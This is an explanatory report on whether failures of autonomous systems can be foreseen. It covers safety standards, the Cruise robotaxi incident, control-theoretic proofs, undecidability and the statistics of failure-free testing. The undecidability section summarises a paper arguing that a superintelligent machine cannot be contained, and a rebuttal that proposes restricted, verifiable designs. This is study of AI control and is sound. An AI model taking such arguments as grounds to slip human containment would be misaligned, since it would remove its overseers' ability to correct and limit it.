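# Whether failures of autonomous systems can be foreseen and managed

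## What it means to foresee and manage a failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for a stretch of time without a person approving each action. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, aircraft automation and software agents. People who build, run or regulate such systems often claim that they can foresee a system's outcomes well enough to keep them within acceptable limits. This report calls that the predictive control claim. It concerns both how the system behaves and what people knew, could have known and did about that behavior.

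In the broad sense, "predictive control" is any attempt to keep a system safe by acting on a model of what the system and its surroundings will do, whether that model is in software or in an engineer's head. In the narrow sense, model predictive control is an engineering method in which a controller repeatedly simulates the near future with a model and takes the first step of the best plan. The claim above depends only on the broad sense, and it is weak where the model is wrong. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that accidents often happen when the controller's model of a process does not match the process.

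### The envelope

The maker of a hypothetical delivery drone clears it to fly over one city, in daylight, in winds of up to 12 metres per second. The drone estimates the wind from how far it has to lean to stay on course, and it lands at the nearest pad if the estimate exceeds the limit.

Those conditions are its designed envelope, the range in which its maker designed it to work safely and claims that it does. For automated road vehicles, the written statement of the envelope is called the operational design domain, and it covers conditions such as road type, speed and weather. The machine's real limits can differ from the documented ones. Our drone might cope with wind of 15 metres per second when empty but tumble at 10 when carrying a large flat box underneath.

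*When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise is tolerable for driving models that turn images and language into driving actions. It reports that a single overall noise limit was too strict in four of six scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario, plus a cap on the rate of severe failures, because two disturbances with the same average error can cause failures of different severity.

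Some systems, unlike the drone, have no stated envelope, so there is no numerical limit to dispute. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending operational design domains from cars to AI systems in general. She argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model while it has too many possible uses to go through.

### Known and unknown scenarios

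Leveson, whom Dobbe quotes, defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. For the drone, being above a crowd and unable to hold position is a hazard. The gust is one of the surrounding conditions, not a hazard.

This can happen without any part breaking. A drone whose wind estimate lags two seconds behind a gust may be working exactly as its designers specified. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers road vehicles that behave dangerously without having a fault, for instance because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly or because their decisions surprise people nearby. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. The circumstance that exposes a weakness (here, the gust) is called a "triggering condition".

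Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list by number. Carried over to the drone, they look like this:

- Area 1, known and not hazardous: a steady wind of 8 metres per second over open ground.
- Area 2, known and hazardous: gusts at the corner of a tall building, which the maker has on file.
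- Area 3, unknown and hazardous: whatever would bring the drone down and has not occurred to anyone at the company.
- Area 4, unknown and not hazardous: warm air from a bakery vent, say, which has not occurred to anyone either and does no harm.

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Engineers can only fix what they have found, so a scenario in area 3 has to move to area 2 before it can move to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a partly automated version of this process. A simulator runs navigation software through generated layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages, and any layout that makes the software violate a safety boundary counts as an area 3 discovery. Engineers then treat it as known, develop a mitigation and try to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

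Strictly speaking, a scenario leaves area 3 as soon as someone identifies it, so the scenarios in area 3 can't be listed, and only the area's size can be estimated. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard still requires makers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The methods the standard recommends include exploring real traffic and running test fleets for a long time.

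### Four kinds of failure

The four areas classify scenarios, but after a crash people ask whether anyone foresaw it and, if not, whether anyone could have. The word "unknown" is too coarse for that question because it covers both what the maker missed and what nobody anywhere knew. The split below is a working distinction and is not taken from any standard.

- Foreseen and accepted. The maker knows that once in a very large number of flights a gust will arrive too suddenly for the drone to land. It routes flights along the river and decides to live with the rest. One day a drone goes into the water.
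- Foreseen, but the safeguard failed. Strong wind is on the hazard list and the automatic landing is there to deal with it. A heavy parcel changes how the drone leans, the wind estimate reads low, and the landing never starts.
- Foreseeable but not foreseen. Two towers funnel the wind into a jet. Any wind engineer could have pointed this out, but the company never asked one.
- Unforeseeable at the time. The glue in the rotor blades weakens on contact with a new roof coating, through a reaction that no laboratory had yet described.

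Whether a failure was foreseen is a matter of record: the hazard list has an entry or it does not. Whether it was foreseeable is a judgement about what a competent analyst would have written down with the knowledge and means of the day. People make that judgement after they know how things ended, which makes it much easier to get wrong. (Courts have to make it too, under rules of their own.)

Whether a failure is foreseeable also depends on when the question is asked. The glue is unforeseeable before the first crash, but it is foreseen by the second if someone investigated the first and passed the result on. The 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* allows for this in a note that a gap in the specification may be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.

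The remedies differ as well. An accepted risk that now looks too large calls for a new decision, a failed safeguard for better testing, and a missed but findable hazard for a better search. None of these helps in the glue case, where the maker can only keep safety margins, monitor the fleet, and have a fallback that works whatever the cause.

### How broadly to describe the event

Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Suppose the drone crashes between the two towers. If the crash is described as "loss of control in wind", everyone foresaw it, since the wind limit exists only to prevent that. But nobody could have listed "a gust of 14 metres per second from the north-east met a drone with a flat box slung slightly off centre, four seconds after a course change", even though it describes the same crash. People can therefore make a crash foreseeable by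 broadening the description, or make it a freak event by adding detail.

In 2023 a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian, stopped, lost track of where the person was, and then pulled over to the side of the road with the pedestrian underneath. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that the company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event. They reply that a vehicle that has just struck someone should not move until it has established where that person is. This in effect redescribes the failure in a way that leaves out the unusual first collision.

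Koopman and Widen seem right here, for a reason that applies more generally. A description is useful for prevention when it is at a level where somebody could have acted on it. "Wind" is too broad to act on, beyond setting a wind limit, and the exact chain of events is too narrow because it will never recur. "The drone can no longer hold position, for whatever reason" is about right, because a designer can specify a response to it without knowing the cause. Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state works at this level and doesn't require a list of the ways a system could enter that state. But a response to "cannot hold position" helps only if the drone can detect that state and still has enough control to respond.

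### Three positions on what control can achieve

The most ambitious position is that outcomes can be fully managed, though people act on it more often than they argue for it. Koopman and Widen see a form of it in ISO 26262, which they read as implicitly treating a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. They add that, in practice, the industry presumes a vehicle is safe once it enters series production and attributes any defect found later to faulty development or manufacturing. Leveson's school shares some of this ambition, since it prefers eliminating hazards through design to making them less probable. But Dobbe, who writes in that tradition, grants that developers typically do not control all the conditions that lead to an accident.

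A more modest position is that the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, can be made reasonable. ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which are expected to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules use the same wording, requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). The January draft also called for driving at least as good as that of a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

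Developers make the same kind of claim in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen note that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case also has to define what "safe" means in it.

Betschinske and colleagues turn "reasonable" into a number using the standard's own example, an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes when it shouldn't. Its unintended braking must be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. To set the benchmark, an engineer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions that year, A. The result, B = M/A, is the average distance between collisions. A safety factor can make the target stricter.

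Such comparisons leave out who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths, and they expect some of those affected to reject it. They would treat safety as a set of constraints, with total risk as one of them.

The third position is that some accidents cannot be avoided. Its best-known proponents are Charles Perrow and John Downer. Perrow's "normal accidents" arise when small, ordinary faults combine in a way no one could have identified beforehand. Downer uses the term "epistemic accidents" for those that happen because well-founded engineering beliefs turn out to be false.

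This is closer to the official wording than it may seem. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) defends the reasonable-risk approach but still says that residual risk can never be fully eliminated, because some uncertainty about the open world will always remain. Both camps therefore expect accidents, but they disagree about whether anyone can know beforehand how many there will be and how bad they will be.

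### Five assumptions behind the claim

A maker who says the drone's risk is under control is relying on five things. Each can fail separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The maker must be able to state the drone's operating limits, and something must detect when the drone reaches them. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot does this. Koopman and Widen point out that without a pilot the job falls by default to the system itself, which must refuse missions outside its limits and respond acceptably when conditions push it past them mid-journey. Wind is relatively easy to handle because it is a single quantity that the drone is at least designed to measure. Learned components also have to handle out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data they were trained on. These are harder because no gauge shows that a limit has been passed. Koopman and Widen warn that if the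 training images included too few people in yellow, the software may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

The list of hazards must be complete enough, but it need not be complete. Nolte and colleagues state that developers cannot foresee every situation. Whether developers can find enough hazards depends on whether the remaining risk comes from a few common hazards or many rare ones. Suppose the drone fleet has ten crashes a year. If two causes produce all of them, fixing both ends the crashes. If ten thousand causes each produce one crash in a thousand years, the total is still ten a year, and fixing the ten causes that showed up this year only reduces it to 9.99. Koopman and Widen call the second pattern heavy-tailed and argue that developers facing it might not be able to find and fix enough hazards before release. They criticize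 ISO 21448 for presuming that risk will already be reasonable at first release, even though the standard provides for later improvement.

Tests must resemble the conditions in which a system will be used. A drone that passed its trials over an airfield in May has shown little about how it will perform over a city in November. Under ISO 21448, tests should cover the scenarios that a system can reasonably be expected to meet in its lifetime, and listing those scenarios takes some foresight. If the tests are simulated, the simulator must also resemble real conditions, so the new UN rules set credibility criteria for virtual test tools.

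Engineers must be able to estimate the rates of rare failures. The usual calculation, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, treats failures as independent events that occur at a constant average rate per distance driven. Failures are not independent when a storm front catches forty drones in the same minute. Koopman and Widen cite a similar case with robotaxis, a mass stranding attributed to a concert that overloaded the phone network. Betschinske and colleagues also note that the required test distance becomes infeasible for highly automated cars if engineers derive it in the same way as for driver-assistance systems. They reviewed the known ways of reducing that distance and found that every one had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing.

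Last, the fallback must work in time. A fallback is whatever takes over when the system can no longer do its task: a simpler controller, a safe stop, or a person. If the drone needs forty seconds to reach a pad and the gust front is ten seconds away, it won't land in time even if the landing procedure is correct. A fallback can also cause harm. In San Francisco, robotaxis have blocked emergency vehicles by stopping in the road when they could not handle a situation. The Cruise car had already stopped, but then dragged the pedestrian while pulling over to the side of the road.

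## Mathematical proofs: guarantees inside a model and limits on prediction

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will always keep a machine within its limits. The proof applies to a model, which is a set of equations for how the machine moves and what may disturb it. It covers every situation the equations allow, including those nobody considered individually. No other evidence for the predictive control claim covers as many situations at once. Many of these proofs are about model predictive control.

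### Planning, acting once and planning again

Suppose a car has to stay in its lane, and its offset from the lane centre, in metres, follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here x is the offset at step t, u is the sideways shift that the steering produces in one step, and w is the shift added by the wind, ruts and slope of the road. The offset must stay within 1 m on either side. The steering can shift the car by at most 0.3 m per step, and the controller has to set u before w is known.

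*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the loop that a model predictive controller runs. For this car, with a horizon of three steps, it goes as follows:

1. Measure the state. The car is 0.8 m to the right of the centre.
2. Use the model to work out where different steering sequences would take the car over the horizon, here with w set to zero. Discard those that break a limit and pick the cheapest of the rest, say −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, which would bring the car to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.
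3. Apply only the first action, −0.3.
4. Measure again and repeat. A gust has added 0.1, so the car is at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the new plan starts from there.

The horizon is short because planning for all future time is usually too hard to compute. But a short horizon can leave the controller with no acceptable plan. A car that looks two seconds ahead and needs four seconds to stop will keep finding acceptable plans until the obstacle is two seconds away, and then it will find none. Engineers want recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at every later step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that replanning does not automatically guarantee this.

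### Invariant sets

Some states satisfy every limit but still lead to a violation whatever the controller does. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of safety on this fact.

The problem arises, for example, with a reversing trailer whose offset doubles by itself at every step, so that x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with the same lane and steering limits as the car and a disturbance of at most 0.1 m. At 0.3 m the trailer is well inside the 1 m limit. But if a disturbance pushes it outwards by 0.1 m at every step, the offset grows to 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and then 1.8 m, even with constant full steering towards the centre.

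If the deviation is no more than 0.2 m, the driver can always keep it within that range. At 0.2 m, doubling gives 0.4 m, full steering subtracts 0.3 m, and the worst push adds 0.1 m, which gives 0.2 m again. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 m is an invariant set, meaning that from every state in it, the controller has a permitted action that keeps the system in it. If such a set lies within the limits, checking a single step from every state in it is enough to show that the controller can keep the system within the limits at every future step.

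Designers use this by requiring every plan to end inside an invariant set, which they call the terminal set. The proof of recursive feasibility is then short. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives it for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, as a proof by induction. In outline:

- At time t the controller has a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that respects all limits and ends in the terminal set. It applies u₀.
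- At time t+1, take what is left of the old plan and append one action that keeps the end point in the terminal set. Such an action exists because the set is invariant.
- The new plan respects all limits, since the old part did already and the appended action is a permitted one. It also ends in the terminal set.
- So there is an acceptable plan at t+1 and, by the same argument, at t+2 and every step after that.

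The controller always has at least this plan available, though it may well find a better one. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) uses the same construction for a controller that predicts from recorded data.

The simplest form of the argument holds only if the car is at exactly the position given in the old plan after u₀ is applied, and a single gust can prevent that.

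### Bounded disturbances and tightened limits

Robust model predictive control allows for disturbances such as gusts of wind. Engineers assume that every disturbance lies in a known, bounded set, and they require the system to stay within its limits for every sequence of disturbances from that set. They plan with tighter limits than the real ones, leaving room for the largest error the disturbances can cause.

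In the lane-car example with disturbances of at most 0.1 m, the car measures its position at each step, so the planner can allow for later corrections. If the controller fixed all its steering in advance, the possible error would grow by 0.1 m per step, and no plan longer than ten steps would fit in the lane. If the car instead corrects each disturbance one step later, it is never more than 0.1 m from the planned path. The planner keeps that path within 0.9 m of the centre and the planned steering within 0.2, so the real car stays within 1 m of the centre and its steering stays within 0.3.

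In his lecture slides *Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković (2016) uses the same one-line equation. He lists ways conventional model predictive control can be fragile, mostly because of limits on the state, and advises building robustness in "rather than hoping to get it for free".

Most machines cannot undo a disturbance in a single step, so the margin has to widen along the plan. For a two-wheeled inverted pendulum (a balancing robot), *Region of Attraction Estimation* (2026) computes each margin as 0.815 times the previous one plus the one-step margin. The margin therefore levels off at about 5.4 times its one-step size, however long the plan is.

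A designer who leaves a margin for large disturbances, to be on the safe side, ends up with a machine that can do less. If the lane car must withstand disturbances of up to 0.3, the corrections use up all its steering and the planned steering has to be zero. The car can still hold its lane, but there is no longer a guarantee that the planner can move it to another position within the lane.

### When the disturbance exceeds the bound

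A car can hold its lane against disturbances of up to 0.3 by steering towards the centre by 0.3, or by the whole offset if that is smaller. If the offset is at most 0.3, the steering cancels it, and the next offset is just the disturbance, which is at most 0.3. If the offset is larger, the steering removes 0.3 and the disturbance adds back at most 0.3, so the offset does not grow. This proves that the whole lane is an invariant set, meaning that a car that starts inside it never leaves.

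Now the car drives onto an exposed bridge, where a crosswind gives a steady w of 0.4. It starts at the centre with nothing to correct, so the first step takes it to 0.4. From then on it steers back as hard as it can, but its offset still grows by 0.1 each step. It reaches 1.0 at step 7 and 1.1 at step 8, when the car leaves its lane.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that |w| never exceeds 0.3. This is false on the bridge, so the conclusion does not apply there. A better controller would not help much, because the wind exceeds the car's maximum steering by at least 0.1 per step. A controller that knew about the wind and steered fully from the start would still pass 1 m, at step 11 instead of step 8.

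The same thing happens if the wind stays at 0.3 but worn tyres reduce the steering to 0.2. The model makes a similar assumption about each of its quantities. For example, it assumes that the car measures its offset correctly.

A false premise does not always cause an accident. A single gust of 0.4 is harmless when the car is at the lane centre but pushes it out of the lane at once when it is at the very edge. After the first step on the bridge, the car can also calculate that w was 0.4 by comparing how far it moved with how far it steered. That is seven steps before it leaves the lane, which is useful if it has a fallback to switch to.

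### Learned models and guarantees with a probability

Designers often don't have good equations for a system, so they fit a model to data. Schoellig and colleagues explain that the analysis then includes the learned model's error in w, with either a fixed bound or a probability distribution. The old theorems still apply, but using them now requires knowing how wrong the model can be.

In model-free reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, without using a model. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for this approach in their comparison of methods. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that learning-based controllers often lack formal guarantees and can behave unsafely during both training and use.

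A learned model may come with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but that estimate is least trustworthy where the designer's starting assumptions are wrong, which is also where it is most needed. Schoellig and colleagues tested such estimates on a small example in which a program learns the height profile of a road from noisy measurements, with one stretch left unmeasured. With the right kind of curve, the program's prediction and uncertainty band were reliable even across the gap. A Gaussian process, a more flexible method that outputs a mean and a spread, also worked well after tuning, with a wider band over the gap. With the wrong kind of curve or the wrong settings, predictions could be both inaccurate and overconfident.

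A simulated car then crossed this terrain under a speed limit, keeping a margin proportional to the predicted spread in its speed. Without a margin, the car broke the limit. A margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations but worsened the car's performance by the controller's own measure. Taking measurements inside the gap improved performance again with no violations, which suggests that data from the right place can partly substitute for a margin.

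Disturbances that follow a bell curve have no maximum size, so no controller with limited steering can keep a car in its lane against all of them. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) addresses this case and, as its title indicates, offers a stability guarantee. Other designs require the car to stay in its lane only with a chosen probability over the planning horizon.

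The guarantee then no longer holds for ever. If the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its lane at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 63% chance of leaving at least once in 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes of driving at ten steps per second.

A cap on the expected total of violations, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as common in reinforcement learning, is an even weaker guarantee. A controller can meet it despite occasionally behaving very badly, if it behaves perfectly the rest of the time.

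*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) instead combines robust model predictive control on a learned model with conformal prediction. Given the model's errors in 99 trials, for example, conformal prediction takes the 95th smallest as the bound, and the next error will exceed it with a probability of at most 5%. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but the next case has to come from the same conditions as the 99 trials. If those trials included no bridge, the 5% limit does not apply on the bridge.

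Designers can also check a learned controller's actions one at a time instead of proving the controller itself safe, so they don't need to understand its internal workings. A predictive safety filter takes each action the controller proposes and looks for a plan that would lead from the resulting state into an invariant set. If it finds one, it allows the action. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the action that makes such a plan possible.

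Another kind of filter uses a precomputed map of all safe states, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. This filter also predicts with a model of the car, so it too fails in a wind the model doesn't account for.

### What no program can decide about all programs

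All these proofs concern systems that people designed or restricted to make a proof possible. If the system can be any program, results in computer science limit what can be predicted about it, however good the measurements are.

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stops if the checker outputs "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

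Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. For any program P and input, one can build a new program that first runs P on that input and then, if P stops, behaves like a program known to have the property. If P never stops, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks the property. (If programs that never output anything have the property, the proof works with the roles swapped.) A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

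*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies this to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The paper assumes the best case for containment, in which people have already written a perfect control strategy in a precise programming language. Containment then requires a function that runs a program if and only if the program will not harm humans.

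Their proof assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input. It uses a program that runs a computation T and then executes an instruction that harms humans, so the program does harm exactly when T stops. An algorithm that could always predict the harm could therefore always predict whether T stops, and Turing showed that no such algorithm exists. The authors conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

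*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the mathematics but argues that the limit applies to methods meant to work on arbitrary programs. No single method is right about all programs, but it is still possible to prove something about a particular program, such as the lane rule, whose proof took a few sentences.

One proposal is to build systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops. If its input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs, but 100 bits would require more than 10^30 tests. It takes less computation to run a "judge" program on every output and substitute a harmless output for any that the judge rejects. A loop around the network, as in a software agent that keeps calling a language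 model, can undo the guarantee that the whole system stops, but a cap on the number of rounds restores it.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They grant that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence would use a general programming language and powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input, and that a machine restricted enough to verify could not help with problems such as epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but this last claim is a judgement about how useful restricted machines can be and does not follow from the theorem.

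The theorem covers only control functions that let every harmless program run. This limit matters in practice because a stricter function could approve only programs it can prove safe and refuse all others. It would refuse some harmless programs, perhaps most of them, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as its definition of harm is right.

Work on "busy beavers" shows how far such partial methods can go. These are very simple programs that run as long as possible, or write as much as possible, before they stop. Alfonseca and colleagues used them to illustrate the difficulty, noting that in 2016 there were still about 40 programs with five internal states that people believed would never stop, but nobody had proved it. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of volunteers worked on the problem using "deciders", each of which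 recognises one pattern of endless running and outputs "halt", "non-halt" or "unknown". The group finished in July 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) gives the computer-checked proof, which settles all 181,385,789 relevant programs. Six-state programs are harder, since one already known by 2016 runs for more than 10^36534 steps before it stops.

Some object that real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking every question about them is decidable. Melo and colleagues answer that deciding these questions for one computer takes a much bigger computer, whose own properties would then need checking. A computer with just one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states.

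For cars and drones, undecidability is probably not the main obstacle, because their makers can choose verifiable designs. It is harder to define the judge, which decides whether an action is harmful. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is a single instruction that the program either reaches or does not. On a road, whether "turn left" does harm depends on where the pedestrians are, so the judge needs a model of the street. Melo and colleagues also regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty of their scheme.

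### Chaotic error growth

Even a perfect model may not allow long forecasts. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points drift apart exponentially, so a small initial error ε grows roughly as ε·e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, until it is as large as the system's ordinary variation. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful for a time

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε).

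How far ahead a prediction holds grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even large gains in precision extend it only a little. If an error doubles at every step, as the trailer's offset does, an error of 1 mm grows to more than 1 m in ten steps. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to a micrometre, adds only ten more steps before the error reaches that size.

The classic case is the weather. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that tiny errors grow fast enough to limit useful forecasts to about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes this limit. It reports skilful forecasts to at least 33 days after using machine learning to adjust the starting conditions. These forecasts were for past dates, so the adjustment could use the weather that followed, which a real forecaster cannot do. The same starting conditions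 helped less in a second, independent weather model, and the paper takes this as a sign that model error plays an important part.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. If a model damps this growth, its long forecasts are weak evidence that the atmosphere damps it too. The two-week limit now looks less certain, but nobody has yet beaten it by that margin when forecasting future weather.

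Chaos is a smaller problem for control than for forecasting, because a controller keeps taking new measurements. If a trailer rolls back unattended, an initial error of 1 mm makes it impossible to predict which side of the lane it will be on ten steps later. But a driver who checks its position at every step keeps it within 0.2 m indefinitely, provided that it starts within that range and the disturbance stays within its bound.

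Chaos does limit how far ahead a designer can foresee the situations a machine will meet. If traffic amplifies small differences as chaotic systems do, a simulated month of driving can show what kinds of situation can arise, but not which of them a given car will meet next month.

### Where the foresight goes

Some papers state what their guarantees depend on. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for a controller that limits disease spread. One of its numbered assumptions is that the prediction model exactly represents the real process and that the transmission forecast is correct over the whole horizon. No epidemic meets that condition. The paper acknowledges that recalibrating the model along the way can disturb the guarantee. It also provides a robust version that tolerates a bounded forecast error, which is an improvement but still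 requires someone to know the bound.

In the lane example, the bound on sideways movement from disturbances was 0.3 m per step. A major strength of such a proof is that a maker who relies on it does not need to list everything that can push a car sideways. The proof covers gusts, ruts, road slope and causes that nobody has thought of, as long as their combined effect stays below 0.3 m per step.

But a cause that nobody has thought of is also the most likely thing to push the total above 0.3 m. The proof replaces the question of whether we have foreseen everything that could push the car out of its lane with the question of whether anything will ever push it by more than 0.3 m in one step. The second question is much better because it includes a number, but algebra can't answer it. The maker has to measure winds, roads and tyres, then decide how far to trust those measurements in places where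 nobody took any, such as a particular bridge.

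## Statistical arguments: what testing can say about rare and unseen failures

A manufacturer that cannot prove how hard the wind will push a car can still drive the car and count its failures, which requires no model of the wind, the tyres or the software. But the failures people most want to rule out are so rare that a test will often end before one occurs.

### Failure-free miles

Suppose a car fails with the same small probability p in every mile, and a failure in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance that it covers n miles without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could be before such a clean result becomes hard to believe. By convention, that means a chance below 5%. Setting the two equal gives

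e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 flights without a crash, a drone maker can claim with 95% confidence that the drone crashes on fewer than 3 flights in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a crash. The 95% is not the probability that the drone is that safe, which also depends on what the maker knew beforehand. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to 4.6 flights in 1,000.

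*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on US roads per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report, though robotaxi fleets have since driven far more.

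The 275 million miles are a minimum, because that figure applies only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. The precision depends on the number of deaths, and the required number is (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive. The required distance grows as the cars get safer, so a car ten times safer would need ten times as many miles.

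Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a system matches the human rate. Test driving before release can therefore provide useful evidence about injuries and minor crashes, but very little about deaths.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has stricter targets. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) turns this requirement into a failure rate. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about 10 million hours. If such an aircraft can fail catastrophically in a hundred ways, each may happen only about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that one of them meets this limit takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about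 340,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

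Testers can fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve, but this may not save them time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the later bugs are so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

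Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. If it receives one a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing this way saves no time unless the tests run much faster than the controller.

Redundancy improves reliability less than it would if failures were independent. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion times. Rushby notes that both experiments and theory contradict the independence assumption. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers working separately tend to get the same ones wrong.

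### What a clean record supports

An operator may care less about the failure rate than about whether the next year will go as well as the last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the answer for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

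t₀ / (t₀ + t).

One way to derive this formula is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. After a time t₀ without failure, each rate λ has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), since high rates would probably have produced a failure by now. Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of surviving a further time t, with these weights gives the formula.

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reaches 50%. To claim that the system will probably run much longer than it already has, the observer needs some other reason to trust it. For example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

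That belief might come from the developer's track record. If all n of its earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will meet its target is (n+1)/(n+2). For ten out of ten this is 92%, which is respectable but far from a one-in-a-billion assurance. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

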